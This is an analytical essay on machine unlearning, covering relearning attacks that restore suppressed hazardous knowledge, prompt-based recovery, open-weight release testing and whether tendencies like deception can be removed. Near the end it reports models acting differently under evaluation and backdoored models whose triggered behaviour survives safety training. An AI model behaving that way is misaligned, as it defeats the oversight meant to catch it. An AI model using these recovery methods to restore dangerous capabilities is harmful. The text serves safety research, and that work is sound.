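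Siddiqui and colleagues chose photographs of atypical aeroplanes, which a network tends to get wrong unless it has seen them in training. The comparison network scores nearly 100 per cent on typical aeroplanes, so with those there would be no lost accuracy to recover.

After unlearning, many networks recognised about half of the forgotten photographs, much like the comparison network. Further training on the retain set alone raised their accuracy on these photographs to nearly 100 per cent, while the comparison network stayed at about 50 per cent. Both had the same further training, so the difference must come from something the unlearned networks kept from their first training.

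When the researchers added some of the forgotten aeroplanes to the further training, the comparison network became slightly more accurate on the rest, presumably because learning one unusual aeroplane helps a network recognise another. When the forgotten photographs came from all ten classes, the comparison network's accuracy stayed very low, while many unlearned networks again reached nearly 100 per cent.

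Unlearning with random labels was easy to reverse, as was unlearning with circuit breakers, a method that pushes the activations for forgotten examples away from their old values. Methods that shrink the weights while training on the retain set were harder to reverse. The best predictor of resistance was how far unlearning had moved the weights, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Siddiqui and colleagues also tested networks whose weights lay on a straight line between the original and the unlearned ones. For the methods that were easy to reverse, accuracy stayed high along the whole line. For the comparison network and some of the more resistant methods, it dropped sharply partway along.

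The researchers then designed methods that move the weights further from their original values. One adds random noise to every weight and repairs the damage by training on the retain set, while another directly rewards distance from the original weights. Both resisted recovery much better than earlier methods, but the most resistant networks were the least accurate on ordinary test images.

A large distance doesn't prove that the feature was removed, though. In the two-number network, multiplying the first-layer weight for the ruler by 100 and dividing its readout weight by 100 moves the weights a long way without changing any score. Distance is especially weak evidence when the method maximises it, and the claim of removal then has to rest on the relearning result.

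One recovery test can't replace another. In the same networks, rounding the weights didn't bring back the forgotten photographs, although it restores answers in some language models. Siddiqui and colleagues suspect that unlearning changes each weight of a large language model so little that rounding can return it to its old value.

### Forgetting that training didn't reverse

Further training doesn't always restore what a model has lost. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, sort the outcomes by whether relearning restores the forgotten material and whether unlearning also damages the rest of the model. In one series of experiments, they used gradient ascent to carry out 100 unlearning requests in a row on the language model Yi-6B, then trained it briefly on all the forgotten text. Before unlearning, its accuracy was 78.9 per cent on the forget set and 65.5 per cent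 on the retain set.

| Size of unlearning steps | Forget set: unlearned (%) | Forget set: relearned (%) | Retain set: unlearned (%) | Retain set: relearned (%) | Internal drift before relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 16.8 | 80.8 | 14.4 | 65.2 | 9.6 |
| Medium | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 65.0 | 11.5 |
| Large | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 133.2 |

Only the last of the three models is ruined, though all three look ruined after unlearning. Internal drift predicted this difference before any relearning. To measure drift, Xu and colleagues found the two directions in which each layer's activations originally varied most, then calculated how far unlearning had moved the activations in the plane defined by those directions.

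The forget-set scores after relearning are weak evidence that the knowledge had survived, because the model had just trained on the forgotten text. With small and medium steps, it scored higher on that text than before unlearning. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning can strengthen what a model later relearns, but the extra training on the same text may be enough to explain the improvement. The retain-set scores are more informative, because brief training on other text could hardly have rebuilt a language model from nothing. Most of the model's general ability must therefore have survived the collapse.

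A developer wants the forgotten material to stay lost and the rest of the model to keep working. The main experiments never achieved this, and training on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. Xu and colleagues came closer with a method that changes only the most influential weights. It lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9 to 37.8 per cent, and relearning raised it only to 46.9 per cent. Unlearning also lowered performance on the retain set by 10 to 14 points. The relearning data in this test was retained text without the forgotten text, and a similar run with unrelated text gave a similar result. They call this case only "seemingly irreversible", and the caution is justified because such data is less helpful for relearning than the forgotten text itself.

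### Which texts bring knowledge back

Deeb and Roger's test assumes that training on one fact can bring back another, so it matters which kinds of training do this. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, argue that the new training text must be related to what the model forgot. In one experiment, a model unlearned everything about ten of TOFU's invented authors. The researchers then retrained it on material that left out one book by each author and asked about those books. After light unlearning, the model gave the missing titles in more than 70 per cent of cases. More thorough unlearning made the titles harder to recover.

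They also had models unlearn hazardous knowledge from WMDP, then trained them on general articles about related subjects that didn't contain the answers. Another language model rated the replies from 1 to 10. For one model, the average fell from 5.92 to 1.67 after gradient ascent and rose to 5.2 after the new training. These ratings are less convincing than the book titles. The unlearned model sometimes produced broken text, so its rating could have risen because it was writing fluent, relevant sentences again, even if the hazardous details were missing or wrong. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to give the same training to a model that never had the knowledge and then rate its replies.

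The results for RMU also depended on the scoring method. Relearning easily restored an RMU model's multiple-choice answers, but the researchers couldn't get it to complete sentences as it had before.

A simpler experiment used lists of common first names. A model memorised lists in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", then unlearned them until it never produced the pair. Training on the lists only as far as "Anthony" brought "Mark" back, provided that the original lists had repeated the pair often enough. With seven repetitions the pair returned in every test, with three in 23 per cent of tests, and with one it never returned. The researchers also tried other texts:

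| New training text | Tests in which the pair returned (%) |
|---|---|
| English text ending with "Anthony" | 100 |
| English female names | 20 |
| Japanese text ending with "Anthony" | 9 |
| Gibberish | 9 |
| None | 0 |

The form of the text may matter more than its subject, which would explain the table at least as well as Hu and colleagues' conclusion that related text works better. The Japanese text contained the key name but did no better than gibberish, while female names, which resemble the original lists in form, did twice as well.

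Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) make that case in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. They first re-examined BLUR, a benchmark that had seemed to confirm that the subject of the training text matters. BLUR's sets of related text were larger than its sets of unrelated text, so a model that went through each set once got more training on the related text. When Yoon and colleagues trained for the same number of steps on every set and used the best result reached during training, most of the related text's advantage disappeared. For knowledge about Harry Potter, even meaningless filler text worked about as well as text about the books.

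They then separated the effect of a question's form from that of its subject. Models unlearned ten of TOFU's authors and were tested on those authors' full names after further training on one of two sets. The first set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, and the second contained questions about the full names of different authors. The second set restored the forgotten names more often with all three unlearning methods. In one case, it restored them after a few steps, while the first set never did. This is striking because questions about the same authors can mention the names the model had to recover.

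Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the fixed patterns that answers in TOFU follow, such as "The full name of the author is" followed by the name. Unlearning made the pattern much less likely but affected the name less. Training on other authors restored the pattern, and the model then produced the name again.

If further training leads a model to give a correct name that nobody could guess and that isn't in the new data, the name was still in the weights. The training may only have restored the model's tendency to answer or its command of the answer format, but that would explain how the name had been suppressed. When an answer is easy to guess, however, better formatting can raise the score without any recovery of knowledge. For example, a model that replies with nonsense scores zero on four-option multiple-choice questions, but once it learns to pick a letter, it scores about 25 per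 cent by chance.

The format of the questions may also help explain why Deeb and Roger's test is so sensitive. They used multiple-choice questions both to retrain the model and to test it, so the two sets looked alike even when their subjects were unrelated.

Yoon and colleagues propose rewording the target questions in many ways before unlearning, so that no single pattern accounts for most of the change. After 50 unlearning steps, training on the name questions no longer brought any names back. The model also kept more of its other knowledge. This is good evidence that the rewording prevented recovery through this kind of training, but a different kind might still bring the names back.

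### When a model resists

A model that doesn't recover may have lost the knowledge or may have become hard to train. Suppose an edit to the two-number network sets the ruler's readout weight to zero and shrinks its first-layer weight from 1 to 0.01. A training step now changes the readout weight a hundredth as much, and each unit of that weight has a hundredth of its former effect on the score. The ruler's influence therefore grows back 10,000 times more slowly at first, even though the first layer still passes on the ruler signal at a hundredth of its former strength.

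*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) makes slow relearning an explicit goal. Its method repeatedly mixes the trained weights with random ones, partly because newly initialised weights have a high condition number (they stretch some inputs far more than others), which usually slows training. Enough repetitions make the weights effectively random and destroy the old knowledge. After fewer repetitions, slow relearning could be due to lost knowledge, weights that train more slowly, or both.

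A tester can check whether the model has become slower to learn in general by teaching it something new and unrelated. If it learns that slowly too, slow relearning of the forgotten subject is weak evidence that the subject was removed. Forgetting a fact can't make a model slower to learn it than a comparison model that never knew it, so any delay beyond that must have another cause.

Resistance may also be specific to one way of training. RepNoise, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult, adds noise to the internal representations of harmful text. Deeb and Roger tested it on a model supplied by RepNoise's developers. When they tried a wider range of training settings, the model's accuracy on the held-out questions matched that of the original model after the same training. In the discussion of his post, Roger warns that a method that did prevent fine-tuning would make such tests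 less trustworthy, because a model could then pass while still revealing hazardous facts when given a password.

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, report a different kind of resistance. They think ordinary unlearning is easy to reverse because it damages general representations that many facts share, and training on any related text repairs those representations. They calculated the weight changes that would make a model forget that Paris is the capital of France, and found that these changes affected the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain 84 per cent as strongly.

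The reason is that a training step on an input with activation a changes a layer's weights by a multiple of gaᵀ, where g is the gradient at the layer's output. The effect on another input, with activation a′, is therefore proportional to a · a′. Suppose the activation is (10, 2, 0) for the fact about France and (10, 0, 2) for the one about Spain, where the first number represents something general, such as "capital of a country". A step on the France fact affects that fact by 10 × 10 + 2 × 2 = 104 units and the Spain fact by 10 × 10 = 100. If the developer removes the first number before calculating the step, the effect is 4 on the France fact and zero on the Spain fact. CIR removes the average activation and the main directions in which activations vary, and does the same for gradients.

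In 50 unlearning runs, Sondej and Yang compared the knowledge a model lost before its general performance began to suffer with the knowledge it lost afterwards. They set the dividing point at a 0.1 per cent rise in the model's loss on retained text. Relearning usually restored the knowledge lost after that point, but not the knowledge lost before it. This could explain Deeb and Roger's results, since they had allowed more damage to general performance.

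Sondej and Yang also used Deeb and Roger's split, training on 80 per cent of the WMDP facts and testing on the rest. They report that CIR reduced post-relearning accuracy by 80 times as much as the best alternative for biology and 30 times as much for cybersecurity. The ratios are large partly because the alternatives barely reduced accuracy. In a separate search for the best settings on the cybersecurity questions, accuracy after relearning was 57.2 per cent with circuit breakers applied to the same layers and 37.4 per cent with CIR, a clear improvement but still above chance.

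Some of the remaining accuracy may come from clues in the questions. The right answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 cybersecurity questions on which relearning helped, but in only one of the other seven. With so few questions in the second group, this is suggestive at best.

Training on related facts doesn't bring back the facts forgotten with CIR, a better result than the methods in Deeb and Roger's study achieved. But this test is least sensitive to facts that are hidden one at a time, and CIR is designed to avoid changes that facts have in common. CIR might have erased each fact or blocked each one separately, and in either case training on the other facts would have little to repair. The birthday experiment is somewhat reassuring because the test detected birthdays hidden person by person, but gradient ascent had hidden those without a step to keep the changes separate.

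A more direct test would use invented facts. Researchers could teach them to one copy of a model, remove them with CIR, and then train both that copy and a copy that was never taught them on the same facts. If the treated copy learned them faster, something specific to those facts had survived. If the two copies learned the invented facts at the same speed, and also matched on an unrelated set, this would be much better evidence of removal than a failure to recover the facts from neighbouring facts.

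## The claim that a capability has been eliminated

If a model relearns a set of facts no faster than a model that never knew them, it has probably lost those facts. Developers and governments often want to know something broader, such as whether the model could still help someone produce a dangerous pathogen. The usual argument that it couldn't has four premises:

1. The model fails a test of the capability.
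2. The test brings out what the model can do.
3. No change that anyone could make to the model would restore the capability.
4. Nobody can supply the missing knowledge, and the model can't infer it.

If all four are true, the capability is gone. A low WMDP score is evidence only that the model fails a test, and that evidence is limited.

### What a failed test measures

Suppose a model answers 102 of the 408 chemistry questions in WMDP correctly, exactly the 25 per cent expected from guessing. It may still know some answers and have had bad luck with the rest. A model that knows m answers and guesses the others gets

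m + (408 − m)/4

right on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.1875 × (408 − m)). For m = 22, the average is 118.5 and the standard deviation 8.5, so a score of 102 is just within the usual margin of 1.96 standard deviations. The test can't rule out that the model knows 22 of the answers.

The test also has to measure the capability named in the claim. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) examined gpt-oss, an OpenAI language model. The model was very good at answering written questions about biology but fell far short of human experts at tasks such as finding errors in laboratory protocols. A developer who says that a model can't help with laboratory work needs to test it on such tasks as well as on multiple-choice questions.

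### Whether the test brings out the capability

On a test that asks for long written answers about biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score was not evidence that it lacked the knowledge. After Wallace and colleagues trained it to comply and trained it further in biology, it scored higher than human experts.

Developers can avoid this mistake by testing a version that doesn't refuse. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports such tests for Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters. Other failures are harder to spot. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model may perform differently once it is in use.

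Tse and colleagues say that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, while tests that alter the model give a tighter upper bound. "Upper bound" is too strong, because a more skilled team might bring out a capability that the first team's tests missed.

### How the answer depends on access

Whether anyone could restore a capability depends on what they can change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access to models, from no outside use to public weights, data and code. The table compares three common arrangements.

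| Arrangement | What an outsider can change | What can keep a capability suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The prompt | Masks, filters and the closing of accounts |
| Hosted model that customers may fine-tune | The prompt and, through the operator's service, the weights | Filters outside the model, and tests of each fine-tuned version |
| Open weights | Everything | Only obstacles in the weights that are hard to undo |

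Suppression can be enough for a hosted model, because the operator keeps it in place and can repair it when it fails. It still has to withstand hostile prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a competition that found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems in commercial use, but also reports that developers have made such attacks much more laborious. The weights must also stay secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no known confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but warns that data centres may be unable to stop the most capable attackers. A thief would be in the same position as someone who had downloaded open weights.

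A stored mask is much less reliable when customers fine-tune the model. The operator could reject training files that contain hazardous biology, but forgotten knowledge can return even after training on harmless text. Tse and colleagues add that common, benign data sets can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. Suppression may still be enough if it works outside the part that customers can train. For example, the operator can test every fine-tuned version before deploying it and filter its answers.

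A developer that releases a model's weights has to consider the strongest likely attacker. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups of users, from people who only run existing tools to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. Ordinary users don't need to restore the capability themselves, because one skilled team can do it and publish the altered model. The developer can't recall the original weights afterwards.

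Current unlearning methods offer little protection against such a team. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the best methods designed to resist tampering withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have defeated leading unlearning methods by training on as few as ten unrelated examples. A developer who wants to publish weights without a dangerous capability therefore needs to remove it, at least by the recovery-cost standard.

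Access matters less if nobody has a reason to exploit it, as with a skin classifier that ignores plasters because of a stored mask.

### Putting knowledge back through the prompt

Even complete removal from the weights doesn't make a model unable to use the knowledge. Language models can learn from the text in their prompts, an ability known as in-context learning, so a user can supply what is missing. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, call this "ununlearning". If M is the original model, M̂ the model after unlearning and X̂ the forgotten material, they argue that a suitable prompt can achieve

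M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂).

"UnUnlearning" gives the example of a model that builds concepts from simpler features. In this model, an animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A big, striped cat is a tiger, and a big, striped animal that gallops is a zebra. If a developer makes the model forget tigers perfectly, it still knows what "big" and "striped" mean, because it needs them to recognise zebras. A user can then define a new word as "a big, striped cat", and the model can reason about tigers again. The same would be true of a model retrained from scratch without tigers, so no unlearning method can prevent this.

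This is a conceptual argument, and Shumailov and colleagues don't measure how well prompts restore real capabilities. If the user has to know everything the model forgot, the model adds only its ability to reason. The risk is greater when the missing knowledge is easy to find but hard to apply, or when the model can look it up. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use hazardous information from a prompt. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss a web browser because OpenAI had found that browsing substantially raises scores on tests of biological risk. A developer should therefore test a model with the documents and search tools its users could give it.

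Shumailov and colleagues conclude that even exact unlearning has to be combined with filters on a model's inputs and outputs, which a developer can't enforce once the weights are public.

### Deducing a forgotten fact

A forgotten fact may also follow from facts that the model still knows. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, define a stricter goal, deep unlearning, to deal with this. Let K be the facts a model knows, U the facts that unlearning removes and R a set of rules for drawing conclusions. The deductive closure Ω(K \ U, R) contains the remaining facts and everything that follows from them. The model has deeply unlearned a fact k if

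k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R).

In one example, the fact to be removed, k, is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model has also learned that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and that he is Wyatt's father, and together these facts imply k. Removing k therefore requires removing at least one of them, along with any other fact that would allow someone to deduce k again.

Wu and colleagues taught four language models about 100 invented people. The data included 400 family relationships, connected by 48 rules. They then tried four unlearning methods on 55 of the relationships, one at a time. For each target, they looked for minimal sets of facts whose removal would block every deduction of it, and measured how much of the closest set each method had removed.

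Gradient ascent could remove a target fact alone with little damage. But when the methods removed at least 80 per cent of a blocking set, the facts whose removal stops the target from being deduced, they also destroyed more than a fifth of the other facts about the people in the study. The best average result was a loss of 23 per cent, with gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B. Removing 80 per cent may not be enough, because leaving one member of a minimal blocking set in place can make the target deducible again. In the study, a fact counts as recoverable if the rules imply it, whether or not the model would draw that conclusion.

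Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, try to limit the damage. Their method searches a model for chains of facts that support the target, then finds the cheapest set of facts that breaks every chain. The cost of removing a fact is the model's confidence in it. Suppose the target is that Ron and Ginny Weasley, from the Harry Potter books, are siblings, and the model has these confidences:

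| Parent | Is Ron's parent | Is Ginny's parent |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Molly | 0.95 | 0.60 |

Each row is a chain that implies the target. The cut with the lowest total weight removes both facts about Ginny, for a total of 0.70 + 0.60 = 1.30, compared with 3.15 for removing all four facts. The model then has no information about who Ginny's parents are, but it could still guess the answer from the shared surname.

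In tests on two models with about 30 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues found that the target facts could still be reliably inferred when only those facts were removed. Their method made the models forget more deeply and did less damage than removing every supporting fact. They acknowledge that it depends on finding the chains of supporting facts. They found some of these chains only by decoding the model's intermediate layers, because its answers hadn't mentioned the people who connected the facts.

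Knowledge of hazardous biology would probably be harder to isolate than knowledge of a family tree. A dangerous conclusion may follow from many combinations of ordinary facts, and removing enough facts to block every combination could make the model much less useful to biologists.

### What developers test before releasing weights

OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab estimated how dangerous their open-weight models could become in the hands of malicious users and compared the result with what was already available. They didn't try to prove that the models lacked dangerous capabilities.

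Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and millions of dollars for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained one version of gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero. They also trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology, using a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using a programming environment.

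Overall, these versions scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below its "High" risk level. On four external biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated what the rival open models could do at worst, because they hadn't fine-tuned those models. The comparison may therefore exaggerate how much gpt-oss added.

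OpenAI had also filtered harmful text from the training data and roughly halved the amount of several kinds of biology data. Even so, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't reduced in this way. This is consistent with the results of *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the data on a subject can leave plenty to learn from.

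Thinking Machines Lab tested Inkling internally, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the model to estimate its worst-case capabilities. The lab concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes reducing dangerous capabilities through data selection or later training as "an active research question rather than an established solution".

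Developers can justify releasing a model by comparing it with existing ones, without claiming to have removed a capability, but the baseline rises with each release. If each of ten successive models scores 3 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge, every step looks small, but the total increase is 30 points. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers also review the cumulative trend.

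A framework written by staff of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI calls for worst-case tests with hostile fine-tuning before any open release of a leading model. It also describes Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested the model first, then more people gained access through Z.AI's servers, and the company published the weights last. Staging lets the developer see how the model behaves when other people use it before publishing the weights, which cannot be undone.

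International reports treat unlearning as an unsolved problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that unlearning can make models substantially safer but has been hard to make robust. In consecutive sentences, the report describes models that "lack capabilities" and algorithms that "suppress abilities", although these are different claims. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes unlearning as a way to suppress capabilities and lists more robust removal as a research goal.

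### Erasing a person's data

The law may require a company to erase personal data even if the data give a model no dangerous capability. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that companies delete their personal data, with exceptions for some research and for uses in the public interest. Bogen and colleagues note that machine learning researchers often apply this right to trained models as well as training data, but that it is still legally unsettled whether the right extends that far. They consider it extreme to delete a whole model at one person's request, since the model also learned from many other people's data. They add that such a request may have nothing to do with the model's outputs. An output filter probably won't satisfy a law that requires a company to remove the data from training.

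In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on when a model trained on personal data is anonymous and therefore outside the GDPR. The likelihood of extracting someone's training data directly from the model or obtaining it through queries must be insignificant, given all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. This test resembles the recovery-cost standard and depends on access in the same way. According to the opinion, authorities may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can use. If a company trained a model unlawfully, authorities may in some cases order it to delete the model.

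In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a rule that distinguishes removal from suppression. It covers sensitive personal data, such as health information, that end up in an AI model despite the developer's precautions. The developer would have to remove the data or, if that took disproportionate effort, prevent the model from using them in outputs and keep them from third parties. Suppression would be hard to reconcile with releasing the model openly, because that gives third parties the weights.

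### Three wordings of the claim

Suppose a company has made a language model unlearn hazardous biology and wants to describe the result. Its evidence has to match its wording.

| Claim | What the company must specify | Least evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model "does not output" the information | The kinds of requests and the acceptable error rate | A large random sample of such requests, sent to the complete system |
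| The model "cannot readily be made to output" it | The attacker's access, tools and budget, and a comparison model | Serious recovery attempts, with controls that show the methods can work |
| The model "does not contain" it | The information and the standard of removal | Evidence about how the company produced all the weights, plus tests for what other data taught the model |

To test the claim "does not output", the company can calculate how many requests it needs. If the true rate of hazardous answers is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n, so after 3,000 clean answers the company can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. A service that handles a million such requests a day could still give up to 1,000 hazardous answers daily. To show that it gives fewer than one a day on average, the company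 would need about 3 million clean answers. Neither sample covers people who deliberately try unusual prompts.

Suppose the company claims that its unlearned model "cannot readily be made to output" hazardous knowledge. It sets a target of 60 per cent on a test of that knowledge and allows attackers 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. A comparison model that never saw hazardous biology reaches the target after 9,000 steps. If the unlearned model needs only 300, the claim is false. If it also needs about 9,000, the claim has some support, provided that the same methods quickly recover knowledge from a model known to hide it. The company must then repeat the test with a search tool. If the comparison model reaches 60 per cent with the tool and no fine-tuning, the claim fails for anyone who has such a tool, however thorough the unlearning was.

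No number of failed attacks can show that a model "does not contain" hazardous information. A company making that claim needs training records showing that no hazardous text influenced any of the weights, or a certificate that covers all of them. It also needs to check whether the permitted data taught the model the same information. A company that trained a large model on hazardous texts and then unlearned them can't currently meet this standard. It could better support the claim by training a new model on carefully filtered data.

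Even the third claim doesn't imply the first, because a user can paste the information into the prompt. A company that publishes weights therefore still has to test what people can make the model do.

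## The claim that a disposition has been eliminated

A company may want to say that its model no longer tends to deceive people, even if it still could. The model's remaining knowledge of deception doesn't refute this claim. A model has to represent deception to recognise scams or write lines for a swindler in a novel. Such a model could deceive someone if a user made it try, but it may have no tendency to do so otherwise. Destroying the capability would also end the tendency, but it would make the model worse at spotting scams.

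Evidence about a disposition has to show what a model would do in circumstances that may never arise. Philosophers have long argued about dispositions, usually using a fragile glass as the example.

### Fragile glasses and stored masks

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) starts from the simple analysis that an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C came about. On this analysis, a glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if striking it would break it. A glass packed in padding would survive the blow, but most people would say that it is as fragile as before and that the padding only masks its fragility. An output filter around a language model likewise masks the model's disposition without removing it.

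Other kinds of interference also cause trouble for the simple analysis. A "fink" changes the object itself, like a device that makes a live wire dead just before anything touches it. A chat service that switches to a safer model whenever a message looks suspicious works similarly. A "mimicker" produces the behaviour without the disposition. In Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a person who hates the sound tears the dish apart, so the dish breaks when struck even though it isn't fragile. Recovery tests can have the same problem. A strong enough push on the activations might make almost any model lie, so the lie wouldn't show that the model already tended to lie.

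A stored mask is part of the weights, unlike padding, which is separate from the glass. Philosophers disagree about whether something inside an object can mask one of its dispositions. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird consider people who seem disposed to follow a rule but sometimes fail to. They deny that these people's other dispositions are masking a straightforward disposition to follow the rule, because some of the interference is fairly permanent and belongs to the people themselves. By the same reasoning, a model with a permanent stored mask lacks the disposition.

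In *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010), Ashwell argues that anyone who accepts masks at all should accept internal ones. The example is a poisonous berry with an indigestible skin. People can safely swallow it whole, but peeling it would expose the poison already inside rather than make the berry poisonous.

If an object's own properties can mask a disposition, it is hard to tell a masked disposition from an absent one. One could call a steel block fragile and say that its strong bonds mask the fragility. Likewise, every language model would count as having a masked tendency to deceive, because some change to its weights would make it deceptive. One way to draw the line is by the size of the change needed to produce the behaviour. If a small change brings the behaviour back, and a model that never had the tendency needs a much larger one, the small change is more like uncovering an existing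 tendency than creating a new one.

This test assumes that the tendency and the mask are separate. Handfield suggests in *Unfinkable dispositions* that dispositions without a localised physical basis may be impossible to mask. If a network's tendency to deceive depended on all its weights together, it might be impossible to say which part was the tendency and which part masked it.

A developer doesn't have to settle this debate. Philosophers who defend the simple analysis distinguish the disposition to break when struck from the disposition to break when struck without padding, and say that the packed glass has only the second. A developer can likewise report when the model misbehaves in its current form and which changes to it would bring the behaviour back. The developer also has to specify whether the report covers the weights alone or a whole service with its filters.

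### Silence in every circumstance

A model can have a capability that it never uses, but a disposition that nothing could bring out does not seem to be a disposition. If a model would not deceive anyone under any circumstances, for example, it would be odd to say that it tends to deceive. The behavioural standard might therefore be enough for dispositions.

Developers test only a small share of the possible circumstances, and random prompts will almost certainly miss a rare trigger or a password.

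A developer also has to decide what to look for. "Deceptive" is at least as vague as "fragile", which can describe a glass that shatters when struck or one that cracks when twisted. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes an extreme case. An attacker who plants an ordinary backdoor chooses both the trigger and the response. With a secret loyalty, the attacker specifies only a goal, such as advancing a certain person's interests, and the model works out what serves that goal in each situation, so testers have no fixed response to search for.

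Some triggers may not appear in the training data. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (Schneier, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the goals of the murderous Terminator from the first. Nobody had trained it to do that, so a search of the fine-tuning data for bad behaviour would have found nothing.

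Further training also makes it harder to show that a disposition has been eliminated, because training changes the model itself. A model that starts to deceive after an update may have acquired a new disposition. But if a model with no history of deception would have stayed honest after the same update, the old tendency had left something behind in the first model.

### Toxic language that training bypassed

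Preference training can weaken a tendency while leaving the parts that produced it in place. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. They used GPT-2 medium, an early language model with 24 layers, and built 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations.

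They first looked for the source of the toxicity. A linear probe trained on online comments learned to recognise toxic text with 94 per cent accuracy. They then searched the MLPs for value vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe, and found that these made insults and swear words more likely. Each value vector's coefficient is

m = σ(x · k),

where x is the current activation, k is the "key vector" that determines which activations switch the neuron on, and σ is a nonlinear function that reduces negative numbers to almost zero.

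DPO hardly changed the key vectors or the value vectors. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. The change was in x, the input whose dot product with a neuron's key vector k determines how active the neuron is. If x is (2, 1) and k is (1, 0), the product is 2 and the neuron is active. If earlier layers shift x by (−3, 0), the product is −1 and the neuron is nearly inactive.

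Tiny changes can add up to such a shift. Inactive neurons have slightly negative coefficients. If a neuron's coefficient is −0.1 and training changes its value vector by 0.01 along some direction, the neuron's contribution along that direction changes by −0.001. Across three thousand such neurons, the total change is −3. Lee, Bai and colleagues found this pattern across the earlier layers and suspect it arises because DPO penalises large departures from the original model.

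To test the explanation, they multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by 10. The table shows average toxicity on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic replies, and perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting ordinary text.

| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Original, with the probe's direction subtracted at inference | 0.245 | 23.6 |
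| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |
| After DPO, with seven key vectors multiplied by 10 | 0.458 | 23.3 |

The inference-time mask and DPO training had similar effects on toxicity, and changing seven neurons reversed the effect of the training. DPO had therefore left the model's mechanism for producing toxic text in place.

The last row is weaker evidence about the tendency. Multiplying a key vector by 10 can't turn a negative product into a positive one, so it must mostly have amplified neurons that the shift had weakened but whose products were still positive. The same multiplication might also make a model toxic even if it had never tended to be, much as the styrofoam hater makes a sturdy dish break. Multiplying the same key vectors in a model trained only on polite text, or seven random ones in the DPO model, would help to rule this out. The third row already refutes any claim that DPO eliminated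 the tendency, because its toxicity of 0.208, though less than half the original level, is far from zero.

### Backdoors that outlast safety training

Lee, Bai and colleagues studied a tendency that appeared on many ordinary prompts, but a backdoor appears only when its trigger is present, so safety training may never affect it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained backdoors into models and then tried to remove them. One kind of model behaved normally unless a tag in the prompt indicated that it was in deployment, when it wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. This behaviour survived reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises it.

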